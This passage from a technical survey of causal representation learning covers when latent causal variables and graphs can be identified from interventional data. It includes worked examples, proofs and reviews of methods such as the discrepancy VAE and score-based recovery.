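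1. B's ratio has a maximum. A difference of two squares has none, unless the two are multiples of each other, so in the second model B's ratio must also be a constant minus one square. We can choose linear coordinates in which that square is a multiple of v₂². Both squares are zero where the ratio is largest, so v₂² is a multiple of z₂². Since the map between the models is smooth and invertible, v₂ is a multiple of z₂.
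2. A's ratio is some quadratic in v₁ and v₂. Wherever z₂ = 0, the true ratio is zero for every value of z₁, so the quadratic cannot contain v₁².
3. That leaves z₁z₂ + ½z₂² = b·v₁z₂ + c·z₂² for some constants b and c. Dividing by z₂ shows that v₁ is a linear combination of z₁ and z₂.

The paper proves the same result for any number of variables. The proof works through the graph from causes to effects and allows interventions that shift means. Once the learned variables are a linear mixture of the true ones, the guarantees for linear mixing apply. Perfect interventions identify the graph and each variable up to order and scale, whereas soft interventions identify only the ancestor relations.

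Counterexamples in the paper show that the assumptions are hard to weaken. With two fewer interventions than variables, even the linear mixture cannot be recovered. Do-interventions help when the mixing is linear or polynomial, but they don't work here because they confine the data to a slice of the latent space, where no density ratio to the observational data exists. The result also fails if the noise can have any distribution.

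It is hard to say how restrictive the Gaussian assumption is. The untreated data alone cannot rule it out, because a suitable mixing function can turn Gaussians into almost any continuous distribution. The assumption only constrains how the environments relate to each other, since one set of variables must make every log ratio quadratic. A user could test this by training an unrestricted classifier to tell each experiment from the untreated data. If this classifier clearly beats one limited to quadratics in shared variables, the assumption is in doubt.

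The paper's estimator consists of such limited classifiers. With equal sample sizes, the ideal classifier's log-odds equal the log density ratio. All the classifiers share one neural network h(x), and the output for the experiment on variable i must have the form

αᵢ − βᵢhᵢ(x)² + γᵢhᵢ(x) + (wᵢ·h(x))².

The first square represents the target's new mechanism, the last square represents its old mechanism, and the linear term represents a shift in the mean. For experiment A, h(x) = z fits exactly, with β₁ = ½, γ₁ = 0 and w₁ = (1, 1)/√2. The nonzero entries of w₁ show that z₂ causes z₁. One penalty favours graphs with few arrows, and another is zero only if the arrows form no loop.

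With ten latent variables, 100 measurements and a random three-layer network as the mixing function, the estimator reached an MCC of 0.98 and averaged 1.6 errors in graphs of about 19 arrows. An ordinary VAE reached an MCC of 0.62, and the linear method of Squires and colleagues reached 0.17. On images of two, five and ten balls whose coordinates were causally related, the estimator's MCC was between 0.87 and 0.94, compared with at most 0.31 for the VAE. The graph scores are somewhat optimistic because the researchers kept as many arrows as the simulation was expected to contain, which a user would not know.

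The interventions in those tests also shifted their targets' means. The theorem holds without such shifts, but the estimator needs them to train well. On linearly mixed data without them, its MCC was 0.05, while a version with a linear encoder reached 0.90. This may be because the formula has no linear term without the shifts, only squares, so the network can learn something like |z| instead of z, and the two are uncorrelated when z is symmetric. Other researchers have since tried the estimator on a physical optical device, the light tunnel, which is a harder test than simulated images.

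### Two variables with any causal mechanism

*Nonparametric Identifiability of Causal Representations from Unknown Interventions* restricts neither the mixing function nor the causal equations. It proves that for two latent variables, an untreated dataset and one perfect intervention on each variable determine the graph and both variables element-wise. Interventional data alone cannot give more than this. The analyst does not need to know which experiment targets which variable, but the theorem has three further conditions:

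- The two variables are dependent if the graph has an arrow.
- Each intervention changes its target's density everywhere, in the sense that the ratio of new to old density keeps rising or keeps falling as the target's value increases. Shifting the mean of a Gaussian does this. Changing only its variance does not, because the ratio turns around at the mean.
- The mechanisms are not fine-tuned to one another, which the paper calls *genericity*.

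The proof is short when the experiments are matched to the right variables in a rival model. The density ratio for the experiment on stress depends on stress alone in both models, so the rival's stress variable is a function of true stress. The perfect intervention on division gives division a distribution that does not depend on stress, and by the percentile argument from paired data, the rival's division variable does not depend on stress either.

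Genericity deals with a rival that swaps the experiments. Such a rival attributes the experiment on stress to its own effect variable, so its cause variable must have the same distribution in that experiment as in the untreated data. It also attributes the experiment on division to its cause variable, so the density ratio for that experiment,

R = p̃(z₁) / p(z₁ | z₂),

must be a function of that cause variable alone. (Here p̃ is the density of division under its own intervention.) Putting these together, R must have the same distribution whether or not someone intervenes on stress. Genericity says that it does not.

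In the Gaussian example, log R is z₁z₂ + ½z₂², which averages −½ in the untreated data. If the experiment on stress shifts the mean of stress from 0 to 2, the average of log R falls to −2.5, so the swap is impossible. The paper argues that mechanisms chosen without regard to one another will generally satisfy the condition. If the analyst knows the targets, the swap cannot arise and the condition is unnecessary.

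Element-wise recovery does not give the size of an effect, but the paper shows that it preserves one measure of an arrow's strength. The measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the joint distribution and the one that results from cutting the arrow and feeding the effect an independent copy of its cause. For two Gaussians with correlation 0.6, the strength is 0.22, and it stays at 0.22 if the analyst has learned the cube of one variable instead of the variable itself.

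To test the theorem, the researchers simulated 50 systems with two latent variables and two measurements. They fitted a normalizing flow, an invertible network with an exact likelihood, for each possible graph and assignment of targets. The correct assignment usually had the highest likelihood on held-out data, and only the correct model gave an MCC close to 1. The method also worked fairly well with three variables and one intervention on each when the causal order was known, a case the theorem does not cover.

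### Two interventions on each variable

For more than two variables, the same paper requires two different perfect interventions on each variable. The analyst must know which two datasets come from interventions on the same variable, but not which variable it is. A laboratory could obtain such a pair of datasets by running one experimental set-up at two settings. The two datasets contain different cases, so their observations are not paired.

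Suppose one experiment draws z₁ from N(0, 1) and the other draws it from N(2, 1), where N(2, 1) is a Gaussian with mean 2 and variance 1. All the other mechanisms are the same in both, so they cancel, and the log ratio of the first density to the second is

−½z₁² + ½(z₁ − 2)² = 2 − 2z₁.

Its gradient with respect to (z₁, z₂) is the difference between the two datasets' scores. It equals (−2, 0) at every point, so it points along a single latent axis. If we instead compare the first experiment with the untreated data, the log ratio is that of experiment A, z₁z₂ + ½z₂², and its gradient is (z₂, z₁ + z₂). The second entry is no longer zero because the untreated mechanism of division depends on stress.

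A shift in the mean could not separate two independent Gaussians when the auxiliary variable was only a label. The difference here is the assumption that both experiments act on the same single variable, which rules out any choice of axes in which the means of both variables change.

The analyst sees scores of the measurements, not of the latent variables, and the mixing function's Jacobian connects the two. Let

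x₁ = z₁ + z₂², x₂ = z₂.

In terms of the measurements, the log ratio is 2 − 2(x₁ − x₂²), and its gradient is (−2, 4x₂). By the chain rule, multiplying this by the transpose of the Jacobian J gives the latent gradient. At z₂ = 1, J is (1, 2; 0, 1) and the measured gradient is (−2, 4), so the latent gradient is

(1·(−2) + 0·4, 2·(−2) + 1·4) = (−2, 0).

An analyst who treated the measurements as the latent variables would use the identity matrix as J and get (−2, 4), which has two nonzero entries. The analyst can therefore look for a decoder whose Jacobian leaves only one nonzero entry for each pair of experiments.

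Each variable needs its own pair of interventions. The pair above identifies only z₁, because replacing z₂ with z₂ + z₁² still gives (−2, 0). A pair of interventions on z₂ rules out this replacement. Its log ratio depends only on z₂, but after the replacement it would depend on both variables, since computing z₂ requires both z₁ and z₂ + z₁².

Varıcı, Acartürk and colleagues (2024), in *General Identifiability and Achievability for Causal Representation Learning*, turn this into an algorithm:

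1. Estimate the score differences of the measurements, both within each pair of experiments and between each experiment and the untreated data.
2. Among all encoders and decoders that reconstruct the measurements, choose those for which the decoder's Jacobian leaves the fewest nonzero entries in the differences within pairs. The true decoder leaves one entry per pair, and no decoder can leave fewer.
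3. Apply the encoder to get the latent variables.
4. Convert the differences from the untreated data in the same way. For each experiment, the nonzero entries are the target and its direct causes, which gives the graph.

They also prove that the analyst does not need to know which experiments match, given an untreated dataset and two sets of experiments, each set containing one intervention on every variable. The algorithm tries every matching between the two sets. A wrong matching cannot both leave a single entry per pair and make the two sets imply the same graph, with no two variables causing each other. Eight variables have 40,320 possible matchings, and each requires its own search for an encoder. Because untreated data are available, the theorem does not need to assume that the variables show only the independences implied by the graph.

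In the experiments, the algorithm's results depended heavily on the accuracy of the scores. Varıcı and colleagues gave the algorithm the correct pairing and the general form of the mixing function, so it had to learn only a matrix. With exact scores and five latent variables, the relative error was at most 0.04 and the graphs were almost perfect. With scores estimated from data, the error was between 0.86 and 1.19, compared with 1 for an encoder that always outputs zero. The graphs had four or five errors, about as many as a graph with no arrows would have. Each environment had only 100 samples, so results might be much better with larger datasets, but the theorem doesn't establish how many samples are enough.

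Some users don't need the latent variables at all. In a longer treatment of the method, Varici and colleagues point out that score differences add up. If one experiment intervenes on stress and another on division, the log density of the measurements after both interventions together is

log p(stress) + log p(division) − log p(untreated),

up to a constant, where each term is the log density in that experiment. This predicts the result of an untried combination directly from the measurements. It requires the two interventions to have different targets, but no encoder.

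Yi, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Modulation Models*, find that many of these proofs, including the one for iVAE, rely on the log density ratio between conditions. Any two models that fit the observed conditions are related by a map between their latent variables that preserves every ratio between those conditions. The theorems differ in how they show that only a few maps can do this. The two models agree about an unseen condition exactly when the map also preserves the ratio for that condition.

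### What a known graph saves

Causal component analysis, which Wendong Liang and colleagues introduced in 2023, assumes that the analyst knows the latent graph and the intervention targets but not the latent variables or the mixing function. For example, an engineer can know how the parts of a machine affect one another without having a sensor on each part.

With this knowledge, one perfect intervention on each variable is enough, because the argument for two variables extends down the graph. The argument starts with a variable that has no causes, since its density ratio depends only on that variable. For each later variable, the ratio rules out dependence on anything except the variable and its ancestors, and the perfect intervention removes the dependence on the ancestors.

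| Latent causal model | What the analyst must know | Datasets for ten variables |
|---|---|---|
| Linear with Gaussian noise | Which dataset is untreated | 11 |
| Any | Which experiments share a target | 20 |
| Any | Which dataset is untreated, and how the rest divide into two complete sets | 21 |
| Any | Which dataset is untreated, the graph and the targets | 11 |

The results in all four rows require perfect single-node interventions. Knowing the graph also saves computation. Fitting one flow per graph was manageable for two variables, but five labelled variables have 29,281 possible graphs.

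Liang and colleagues show that even when the graph is known, each intervention must change its target's density almost everywhere. Suppose two drugs act only on cells where stress and division are already high. Among the remaining cells, the densities are the same in every dataset, so a nonlinear map could blend the stress and division programs there without changing any of the data.

### Recovering only the variables that the experiments reach

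Real interventions are often soft and hit several variables at once. Ng and colleagues allow such interventions with additive Gaussian noise, at the cost of many more environments. Acartürk, Kulkarni and colleagues (2026), in *Block Disentanglement in CRL*, give up on separate variables instead and ask when the *active block*, which contains every variable that at least one experiment targets, can be recovered as a whole. Two conditions replace the requirements that interventions be perfect, paired, single-node, and different in density almost everywhere:

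- *Ancestral closure*: every direct cause of a variable in the block is also in the block.
- *Collective rank diversity*: at almost every value of the latent variables, the score differences between the experiments and the untreated data point in as many independent directions as the block has variables.

Suppose division also raises a protein-making program z₃, and two experiments each shift the noise of both stress and division. The first raises both noise means by 1. The second raises the mean of the stress noise by 1 and lowers the mean of the division noise by 1. The score differences, in the order division, stress, protein, are (1, 2, 0) and (−1, 0, 0). They are not parallel, so the two experiments identify stress and division as a block. If the second experiment had instead doubled the shifts of the first, its score difference would have been (2, 4, 0), which is parallel to (1, 2,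 0), and rank diversity would have failed.

If the experiments shift only the noise of division, ancestral closure fails. The difference is then a multiple of (1, 1, 0), so its entry for stress is nonzero even though no experiment targets stress. An encoder can reduce this to one nonzero entry by learning z₁ + z₂, which equals ε₁, the noise of division. The method would therefore return this noise instead of division.

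The proof collects the score differences in a matrix with one row per latent variable and one column per experiment. A score difference involves only the targets and their direct causes, so under ancestral closure every row outside the block is zero. An encoder qualifies if its own version of the matrix is zero outside a set of coordinates of the same size as the block. The Jacobian of the map between true and learned variables turns one matrix into the other. Because the columns span every direction within the block, the encoder's matrix would have a nonzero entry outside the chosen set if the block, written as a function of the learned coordinates, depended on any of the remaining ones. The chosen coordinates therefore depend only on the block. The remaining coordinates have no such guarantee, so the one for the protein program may also contain stress and division.

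This result complements the invariance principle of Yao and colleagues, which recovers variables that stay the same. The result still requires independent samples, exact reconstruction, the right number of latent variables and a known block size.

Acartürk and colleagues tested score-based recovery on greyscale images, taken by two cameras, of a simulated robot arm with six joints. An autoencoder compressed each image, and classifiers then learned to distinguish the datasets. The gradients of the classifiers' log-odds provided estimates of the score differences, and a second autoencoder learned the latent variables from these estimates.

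The first test met the stricter assumptions, with independent poses and a pair of perfect interventions on each joint, so the goal was to recover each joint angle separately. The table compares the mean squared errors, in squared radians, with those of RoboPEPP, a pose estimator that learns from labelled images.

| Joint | Score-based, no labels in training | RoboPEPP, 1% of labels | RoboPEPP, 5% of labels | RoboPEPP, all labels |
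|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.083 | 0.136 | 0.075 | 0.003 |
| 2 | 0.015 | 0.039 | 0.017 | 0.001 |
| 3 | 0.217 | 0.237 | 0.134 | 0.007 |
| 4 | 0.035 | 0.053 | 0.024 | 0.003 |
| 5 | 0.198 | 0.253 | 0.153 | 0.010 |
| 6 | 0.080 | 0.200 | 0.081 | 0.011 |

The typical error of the score-based method was about 7 degrees for joint 2 and 27 degrees for joint 3. The researchers emphasise that this is comparable to RoboPEPP with 5% of the labels, or about 6,500 poses. But the score-based method also used 1,000 labelled poses after training, to convert each learned coordinate into an angle. RoboPEPP with 1% of the labels, or about 1,300 poses, may therefore be the fairer comparison, and the score-based method was better than that version on every joint. The score-based method had trouble whenever a camera could not see a joint, because the images then no longer determined the pose. This is why the set-up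 needed two cameras.

The second test broke most of the theorem's assumptions. It used videos of a controller moving the arm from one pose to another, and consecutive frames were strongly dependent. Each environment mainly moved one joint but also moved the others slightly. There was no untreated dataset, so the classifiers compared the first half of each movement with the second half. The learned representation had between 8 and 32 coordinates for six joint angles, and a penalty pushed the score differences into six of those coordinates.

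With 32 coordinates and no penalty, those six predicted the joint angles with an R² of 0.23, against 0.77 for all 32. With the penalty, the six reached 0.61 and all 32 reached 0.67. The penalty concentrated most of the information in the chosen coordinates but somewhat reduced the total. The results were similar for other numbers of coordinates and when each environment moved two joints, though every figure comes from a single random seed.

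This is weaker evidence for block recovery than it may seem, because the experiments moved all six joints. The active block was therefore the arm's entire state, and there were no other causal variables to separate it from. A plain autoencoder with six coordinates would also have had all its information in six coordinates, without using the interventions. A more demanding test would be to intervene on only some of the joints while the others continued to move, and check that the chosen coordinates carried no information about the others.

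## Building the assumptions into a variational autoencoder

Most of these methods train a neural network, often a VAE. A VAE is a procedure for fitting a model, and whether the model's variables are identifiable depends on its prior, the functions its decoder can represent, and the data. For example, iVAE and an ordinary VAE can use the same decoder and training algorithm, but only iVAE's prior, which changes with an observed label, can rule out rotations of the latent axes.

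### What training leaves open

The theorems assume that the model fits the data distribution perfectly. Training instead maximises the ELBO on a finite dataset, and

ELBO = log p(x) − KL(q(z | x) ‖ p(z | x)).

Here p(z | x) is the true posterior, the distribution of the latent values given the measurements under the current prior and decoder. Training therefore favours decoders that fit the data and have posteriors the encoder can match.

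Suppose two independent latent variables affect two measurements through the mixing columns (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), and both measurements have the same small amount of noise. A little more of one variable can make up for a little less of the other, so their posterior correlation is about −0.6. The usual encoder treats the latent variables as uncorrelated, so even the best such encoder leaves a gap of −½ log(1 − 0.6²) = 0.22 per observation between the log-likelihood and the evidence lower bound, which is what training maximizes. Neither more data nor less noise shrinks this gap. A wrong decoder with perpendicular columns has no gap, so it achieves a higher bound whenever its average log-likelihood is less than 0.22 below the correct decoder's. An encoder that can represent correlations avoids this problem.

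A VAE can also leave a latent variable unused, a failure called posterior collapse. If the decoder ignores z₃, the encoder can return the prior for z₃ without penalty. Vishnubhatla, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Proxy-Guided Measurement Calibration*, cite a 2021 proof by Wang and colleagues that collapse occurs exactly when the latent variable is not identifiable. Their own method uses VAEs to learn the true severity of disasters and the bias in reported losses. The argument for estimating the effect of the bias then treats both learned variables as observed, so if training had mixed the two, the estimate could be wrong even though the argument is valid.

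Local optima are another problem. In *Identifiability of deep generative models without auxiliary information*, Kivva, Rajendran and colleagues (2022) computed the likelihood numerically for 50 small models, and the true parameters gave the best fit every time. But some of the likelihood curves were not convex, so gradient training might never reach the best fit. They say their theorems apply only to the likelihood, and they leave the ELBO and finite samples as open questions. Even a good starting point may not help, as in the earlier toy example where training moved a VAE away from the correct solution.

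The user also has to choose the number of latent variables. In theory it can be the smallest number that fits perfectly, but no number fits a finite sample perfectly. Several true variables have to share a coordinate if the model has too few, and the spare coordinates may collapse or divide a variable between them if it has too many.

### Learning variables and graph from pairs

*Weakly supervised causal representation learning* presents two kinds of VAE based on its theorem about paired observations. In one, the explicit latent causal model, the latent variables are the causal variables. The prior contains a learnable graph and one learnable mechanism per variable, which together define the joint density of the latent variables before and after an intervention. Training maximises the ELBO for pairs of observations, either separately for each possible graph or while learning the graph by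 gradient descent.

On simple datasets, this model found the right variables and graph when training reached the best solution. But training often got stuck at wrong graphs. Suppose the true arrow is z₁ → z₂ and the model has it reversed. The encoder adapts its variables to the reversed arrow. Correcting only the arrow or only the variables may then worsen the fit, because the two would no longer match.

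The implicit latent causal model avoids this by making the noise values its latent variables. As the earlier section on pairs explained, an intervention changes only the equivalent noise value of its target, so the encoder can find the target without knowing the graph. The prior has three parts:

- Every target, including "none", is equally likely.
- The noise values before the intervention are independent standard Gaussians.
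- After the intervention, the noise values of all variables except the target are unchanged. A network sᵢ turns the target's new noise value into its new causal value, which must be a standard Gaussian whatever the other noise values are.

In the earlier example with z₁ = e₁ and z₂ = z₁ + e₂, the network for z₂ satisfies the prior by adding e₁ to the equivalent noise value, which gives z₂. The network's dependence on e₁ now represents the arrow from z₁ to z₂, so training needs no separate graph. Requiring Gaussians loses no generality here, because the theorem recovers each variable only up to an invertible function, which can make any continuous variable Gaussian.

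Training repeats these steps:

1. Encode both images as distributions over noise values.
2. Give each coordinate a probability of being the target, which is higher the more its mean changed.
3. For each possible target, set all the other coordinates to the same value in both images.
4. Compute the prior density, decode both images, and average over the possible targets.

An extra loss term keeps the average target probabilities spread out, so that the model does not attribute every change to a few coordinates. Partway through training, the algorithm tests which noise values each network uses, puts the variables in a causal order, and from then on lets each network use only variables earlier in that order. After training, analysing the networks or running a standard causal discovery method on the learned variables can recover the graph.

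The paper tested the model on a two-variable toy system and two image datasets. Causal3DIdent shows an object under a spotlight. Its causal variables are the object's colour, the spotlight's colour and the spotlight's position, and the researchers linked them using six different graphs. CausalCircuit shows a robot arm that can press touch-sensitive lights, which can affect other lights. The table gives a disentanglement score, where 1 is perfect, and the average number of errors in the graph found by causal discovery.

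| System | Implicit causal model: score | Graph errors | VAE assuming independent factors: score | Graph errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-variable toy | 0.99 | 0 | 0.35 | 1 |
| Causal3DIdent | 0.99 | 0 | 0.82 | 1.67 |
| CausalCircuit | 0.97 | 0 | 0.34 | 5 |

Both models trained on the same kind of pairs, so the causal prior probably accounts for most of the difference. In the trained model, changing a coordinate has a different effect from intervening on it. When the researchers changed only the arm's coordinate, the arm moved and the lights stayed the same. When they intervened on the arm's position, the model also computed the consequences, and lights came on.

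These simulations were built to meet the theorem's assumptions. In synthetic tests with linear causal equations and mixing by a rotation, the model worked reliably with up to about ten variables. With more, it recovered both the variables and the graph less accurately. The paper describes the setting as still far from practical.

### Soft interventions without pairs

*Identifiability Guarantees for Causal Disentanglement from Soft Interventions* (Zhang, Squires and colleagues, 2023) uses separate groups of untreated and treated cells because Perturb-Seq cannot provide paired observations. It assumes polynomial mixing and at least one single-node intervention on every latent variable. The interventions may be soft, and the analyst need not know their targets or the number of latent variables.

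Polynomial mixing reduces the problem to a linear mixture, as in the affine recovery theorem of Ahuja and colleagues. With one intervention per variable, the next step in the proof is to find a combination of coordinates whose distribution changes in only one experiment. A variable without causes has this property. The distribution of a combination containing an effect should change in at least two experiments, the one on the effect and one on any of its causes. Setting aside the variables without causes and repeating the search gives the ancestor relations.

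This argument fails if a linear combination of variables can cancel an intervention's effect. Suppose z₂ = z₁ + ε₂, and each experiment only shifts the mean of its target's noise. Then the experiment on z₁ does not change z₂ − z₁, and a model with the arrow reversed fits all the data. Zhang and colleagues exclude such cases by assuming *linear interventional faithfulness*, which means that adding a linear combination of certain other variables to the target, or to its most immediate effects, never cancels the intervention's effect. If instead z₂ = z₁² + ε₂ and the experiment raises the variance of z₁ from 1 to 4, the mean of z₂ + c·z₁ rises from 1 to 4 for every c, so adding a multiple of z₁ cannot cancel the change.

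Finding the direct arrows requires another assumption. Suppose protein production depends on stress and division only through (z₁ + z₂)². Replacing z₂ with z₁ + z₂ then removes the direct arrow from stress to protein production. If we assume that no such replacement can remove an arrow from the true graph, the true graph is the one with the fewest arrows.

Even then, the theorem determines only the graph and the intervention targets, up to relabelling. It does not recover the variables one by one, because with soft interventions, adding z₁ to z₂ always gives another valid model. Komanduri and colleagues call the result "affine and permutation equivalent" identifiability, which is easy to mistake for element-wise recovery.

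The model can still predict the effect of combining two interventions with different targets. Even if a learned variable mixes a true variable with its causes, it has the correct distribution once those causes are fixed, so the analyst can generate the correct measurements by replacing the two changed mechanisms and leaving the others alone.

Near-violations of faithfulness may be a problem in practice. Uhler and Zhang point out that, for observed Gaussian variables, exact violations of ordinary faithfulness are negligible, but near-violations that a finite sample can't distinguish from exact ones can fill almost the whole space of models as the number of variables grows. The linear version of faithfulness probably has a similar weakness.

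### The discrepancy VAE

Zhang and colleagues' method, the discrepancy VAE, learns by comparing groups of cells:

1. Encode each untreated cell as a vector of noise values, with a standard Gaussian prior.
2. Use a second network to turn the experiment's label into a target variable and a shift.
3. Add the shift, pass the result through a layer that computes the causal variables, and decode it into a "virtual" treated cell.
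4. Compare the virtual cells with the real treated cells.

The comparison uses the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). Let k be a similarity that is near 1 for two similar cells and near 0 for very different ones. With v for virtual cells and r for real ones,

MMD² = average k(v, v′) + average k(r, r′) − 2 · average k(v, r).

With unlimited data, the MMD is zero only if the two distributions match. The full loss combines it with the usual VAE terms for untreated cells and a penalty on the causal coefficients. Training starts with the reconstruction term alone, then gradually adds the other VAE term and the MMD. At first the second network can spread a shift over several variables, but during the second half of training it is gradually restricted to one.

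The researchers also prove that minimising this loss recovers the graph, but the proof assumes that the prior equals the true noise distribution, the encoder and decoder are deterministic, and the data are unlimited. It also requires the algorithm to choose, among the solutions with the lowest loss, the graph with the fewest ancestor relations and then the fewest arrows. The software uses a random encoder and replaces this exact search with a single penalty, so the proof does not cover it.

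There is a bigger mismatch in the causal layer. The software uses linear causal equations and interventions that only shift the noise, so

z = (I − A)⁻¹(noise + shift).

The first layer of an ordinary neural decoder can do this matrix multiplication. A model with no arrows can therefore generate exactly the same cells under every perturbation, single or combined, and it has a lower penalty on its coefficients. Any arrows that the software reports must come from imperfect training or the networks' limitations.

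The researchers tested the method on a Perturb-Seq dataset by Norman and colleagues, who had used CRISPR to increase the activity of one or two of 105 genes per cell. They trained it on 8,907 untreated cells and on cells with a single targeted gene, and kept all 112 two-gene combinations for testing. The R² between predicted and actual mean expression on these combinations averaged 0.98 over all 5,000 genes and 0.88 over the 20 genes that changed most. For some pairs, such as ETS2 with DUSP9, the method predicted the wrong groups of cells, perhaps because the two genes interact.

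They also removed parts of the model to see how much each contributed:

| Version | MMD on unseen pairs (lower is better) | R² on unseen pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.432 | 0.978 |
| Without the causal layer | 0.427 | 0.978 |
| Without distribution matching | 3.36 | 0.972 |

Removing the causal layer made no practical difference, as expected from the matrix argument. Removing the distribution matching made the predicted distributions much less accurate but barely changed R². A high R² over all genes is therefore weak evidence of good prediction, and even weaker evidence that the latent variables are right.

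For prediction, the team used 105 latent variables, one for each gene. To find a graph, they reduced the number until every latent variable was the target of some experiment, which left seven. They then trained the model several times and kept the graph with the fewest arrows. It contained two known relationships, DUSP9 to MAPK1 and DUSP9 to ETS2. This is encouraging, but it is little evidence that the rest of the graph is correct, because the loss cannot determine the graph.

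### Separating the response from the background

A single-cell experiment may also leave most of a cell's programs unchanged. In *What Makes a Representation Good for Single-Cell Perturbation Prediction?* (2026), Jiang, Liu and colleagues argue that models that ignore this tend to mix background variation into the variables meant to represent the perturbation. Their PerturbedVAE has separate latent variables for the background and the response. In its prior, linear causal equations with Gaussian noise relate the response variables, and the coefficients, means and variances can depend on which genes the experiment targeted.

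The mixing function can be any smooth invertible function. For d response variables, the theorem requires 2d perturbations besides the untreated cells, with enough variety in the means and variances, much as iVAE does. With 105 single-gene conditions, d can therefore be at most 52. Each response variable must also be cut off from all its causes in at least one condition. If these requirements hold, the response variables are identifiable up to order, scale and shift, and the background variables up to a linear mixture.

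The remaining condition concerns an alignment term in the ELBO loss. For each treated cell, the method draws an untreated cell and penalises the squared distance between their background codes. The theorem assumes that the two codes become equal. But two randomly chosen cells usually have different backgrounds, so their codes can only match every time if the background code is constant and therefore useless. If each background coordinate has variance 1, the squared difference between two independent cells averages 2 per coordinate. The theorem requires pairs with the same background, which a simulator could supply but Perturb-Seq cannot. With unpaired cells, the penalty only pushes the background code to vary less.

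In simulations, the alignment term helped the background block far more than the response variables. Adding it raised the R² for the background block from 0.66 to 0.97 and the MCC for the response variables from 0.81 to 0.86.

On the Norman dataset, with all 105 genes, the typical error in predicting single-gene perturbations was 0.400 with alignment and 0.416 without it. The error was 0.412 for the best earlier latent causal model and 0.556 for the discrepancy VAE. Most of the improvement over the discrepancy VAE therefore came from something other than alignment.

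PerturbedVAE also predicted the effects of unseen two-gene combinations better than several large models pretrained on single-cell data. But a simple linear model that adds the effects of the two genes had a slightly lower error, 0.442 against 0.449. Jiang and colleagues note that the linear model's R² for individual cells was negative, while PerturbedVAE's was 0.984, so the two measures rank the models differently. The linear model's low error suggests that most effects in this dataset roughly add up, so predicting them well is poor evidence that a model has found the causal structure. The theorem also does not guarantee these predictions, since it covers only the perturbations in the training data.

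### Clusters instead of labels

If the data fall into clusters, a VAE may not need labels. Kivva and colleagues assume that the latent variables follow a mixture of Gaussians and that the decoder is piecewise linear, as ReLU networks are. The measurements may contain noise with a known distribution. The analyst does not need to know how many clusters there are or which cluster an observation belongs to.

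Their theorems guarantee more as the assumptions get stronger:

| Added assumption | What can be recovered |
|---|---|
| The decoder is one-to-one in at least some region and almost never maps infinitely many latent values to the same measurement | The distribution of the latent variables, up to an affine map |
| The decoder is continuous and one-to-one everywhere | The decoder as well, and so each observation's latent values, up to an affine map |
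| The latent variables are independent within each cluster, and for some two clusters their variance ratios all differ | The same quantities, up to order, scale and shift |
| The clusters come from several hidden discrete variables, each affecting a sufficiently distinct set of latent variables | Also the number of discrete variables, their possible values and their joint distribution |

The first result holds because a Gaussian mixture's density in one small region determines its density everywhere. If two models fit the same data, there is a small region where both decoders are linear and one-to-one. The two latent densities must match there after an affine change of coordinates, so they match everywhere after the same change.

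This argument fails if the decoder folds the latent space. With the decoder |z| and three equally likely clusters of equal variance, centres at −2, −1 and 3 give the same data as centres at −2, 1 and 3, but no affine map turns one set of clusters into the other.

The third result uses the same calculation as the two-environment case, with clusters in place of environments. Like iVAE, it requires independence that is unlikely when the latent variables cause one another. Without that independence, the latent variables can be recovered only up to an affine transformation. Methods for linear mixing could then use interventions to separate them. With one cluster, the model is an ordinary VAE with a piecewise-linear decoder, and the theorem does not resolve the usual rotation ambiguity.

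Kivva and colleagues tested whether training gives stable results by training a mixture VAE ten times on images of handwritten digits. The average correlation of matched coordinates between runs was about 0.70 and rose to 0.91 after a linear alignment, which is consistent with recovering the latent variables up to an affine transformation. However, the true latent variables of handwritten digits are unknown, and all ten runs could share the same error. Piecewise-linear decoders are also brittle in the same way as polynomial ones.

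It might seem safer to make no assumption about the latent distribution and learn it along with everything else. Cui and Xu (2026), in *Identifiability of Latent Variable Models with Flexible Latent Distributions*, show what this costs when every measurement is binary, as in an exam with right and wrong answers. The probability of a 1 on item j is

P(xⱼ = 1 | z) = f(βⱼ + αⱼ · z),

where f is a known increasing function, βⱼ sets how easy the item is, and αⱼ says how strongly it depends on each latent variable.

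These parameters can absorb any affine map of z. Scaling the latent variables to be uncorrelated with variance 1 removes some of this freedom by convention but still allows any rotation. Adding items does not determine the rotation, because the same rotation can be applied to every αⱼ. Analysts often choose the rotation that makes the αⱼ easiest to interpret, but it fits the data no better than any other.

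Cui and Xu prove that, for almost all parameter values, the data leave a further ambiguity besides the rotation. For example, a small change in βⱼ can be offset by a change in the latent distribution so that every pattern of answers keeps the same probability. Under their conditions, this extra ambiguity is at most a constant times exp(−c(log p)²) for p items. Going from 100 items to 10,000 doubles log p, which quadruples the exponent. With many items, the extra ambiguity hardly matters for estimation, and the rotation is the main obstacle to interpreting individual latent variables.

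### When the labels are the causal variables

CausalVAE, which Mengyue Yang and colleagues introduced in 2021, uses much stronger supervision. It needs the true causal variables as labels, as *Weakly supervised causal representation learning* points out. Like the discrepancy VAE, it turns independent noise terms into causal variables through a linear layer with a learnable graph and then decodes them. Its loss combines the ELBO with terms that tie each latent variable to a label and discourage loops in the graph.

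Suppose each image shows a lamp, a pendulum and the pendulum's shadow, and is labelled with the lamp's position, the pendulum's angle and the shadow's length. A network that predicts these labels from the image has learned to measure variables that someone had already chosen, which an ordinary regression could also do. A match between CausalVAE's latent variables and the labels therefore shows that the supervision worked, but not that the method can discover causal variables.

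Anyone who has the labels can look for the graph without using the images. But without interventions or further assumptions, the labels narrow the graph only to a Markov equivalence class, so a claim about the direction of an arrow needs separate support. If an unlabeled factor, such as the height of the camera, also affects the image, the labels do not guarantee that the model will keep it separate from the pendulum's angle.

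Such a model can still be useful for generating images. For example, it can show what happens to the shadow when the lamp moves, provided the graph and equations are right. The labels in a Perturb-Seq experiment provide much less information. They record which gene the experimenters targeted in each cell, but not how active any program was. Recovering the programs from these labels is a different task, which CausalVAE does not attempt.

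## Checking whether the variables were recovered

Wrong variables can fit the data as well as the true ones, so researchers test their methods on data whose true latent values they know, and compare those values with the learned ones. This comparison can mislead if the measure does not suit the claim being tested, or if the data came from a simulator built to meet the method's assumptions.

### Matching the measure to the claim

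The most common measure is the mean correlation coefficient (MCC). To compute it, researchers correlate every learned coordinate with every true variable, take absolute values, find the one-to-one matching with the highest total, and average the matched correlations. *Who Guards the Guardians?* (Joshi, Saulus and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 62 papers on causal representation learning and nonlinear ICA. MCC was the main measure in 25, R² in nine and DCI in two.

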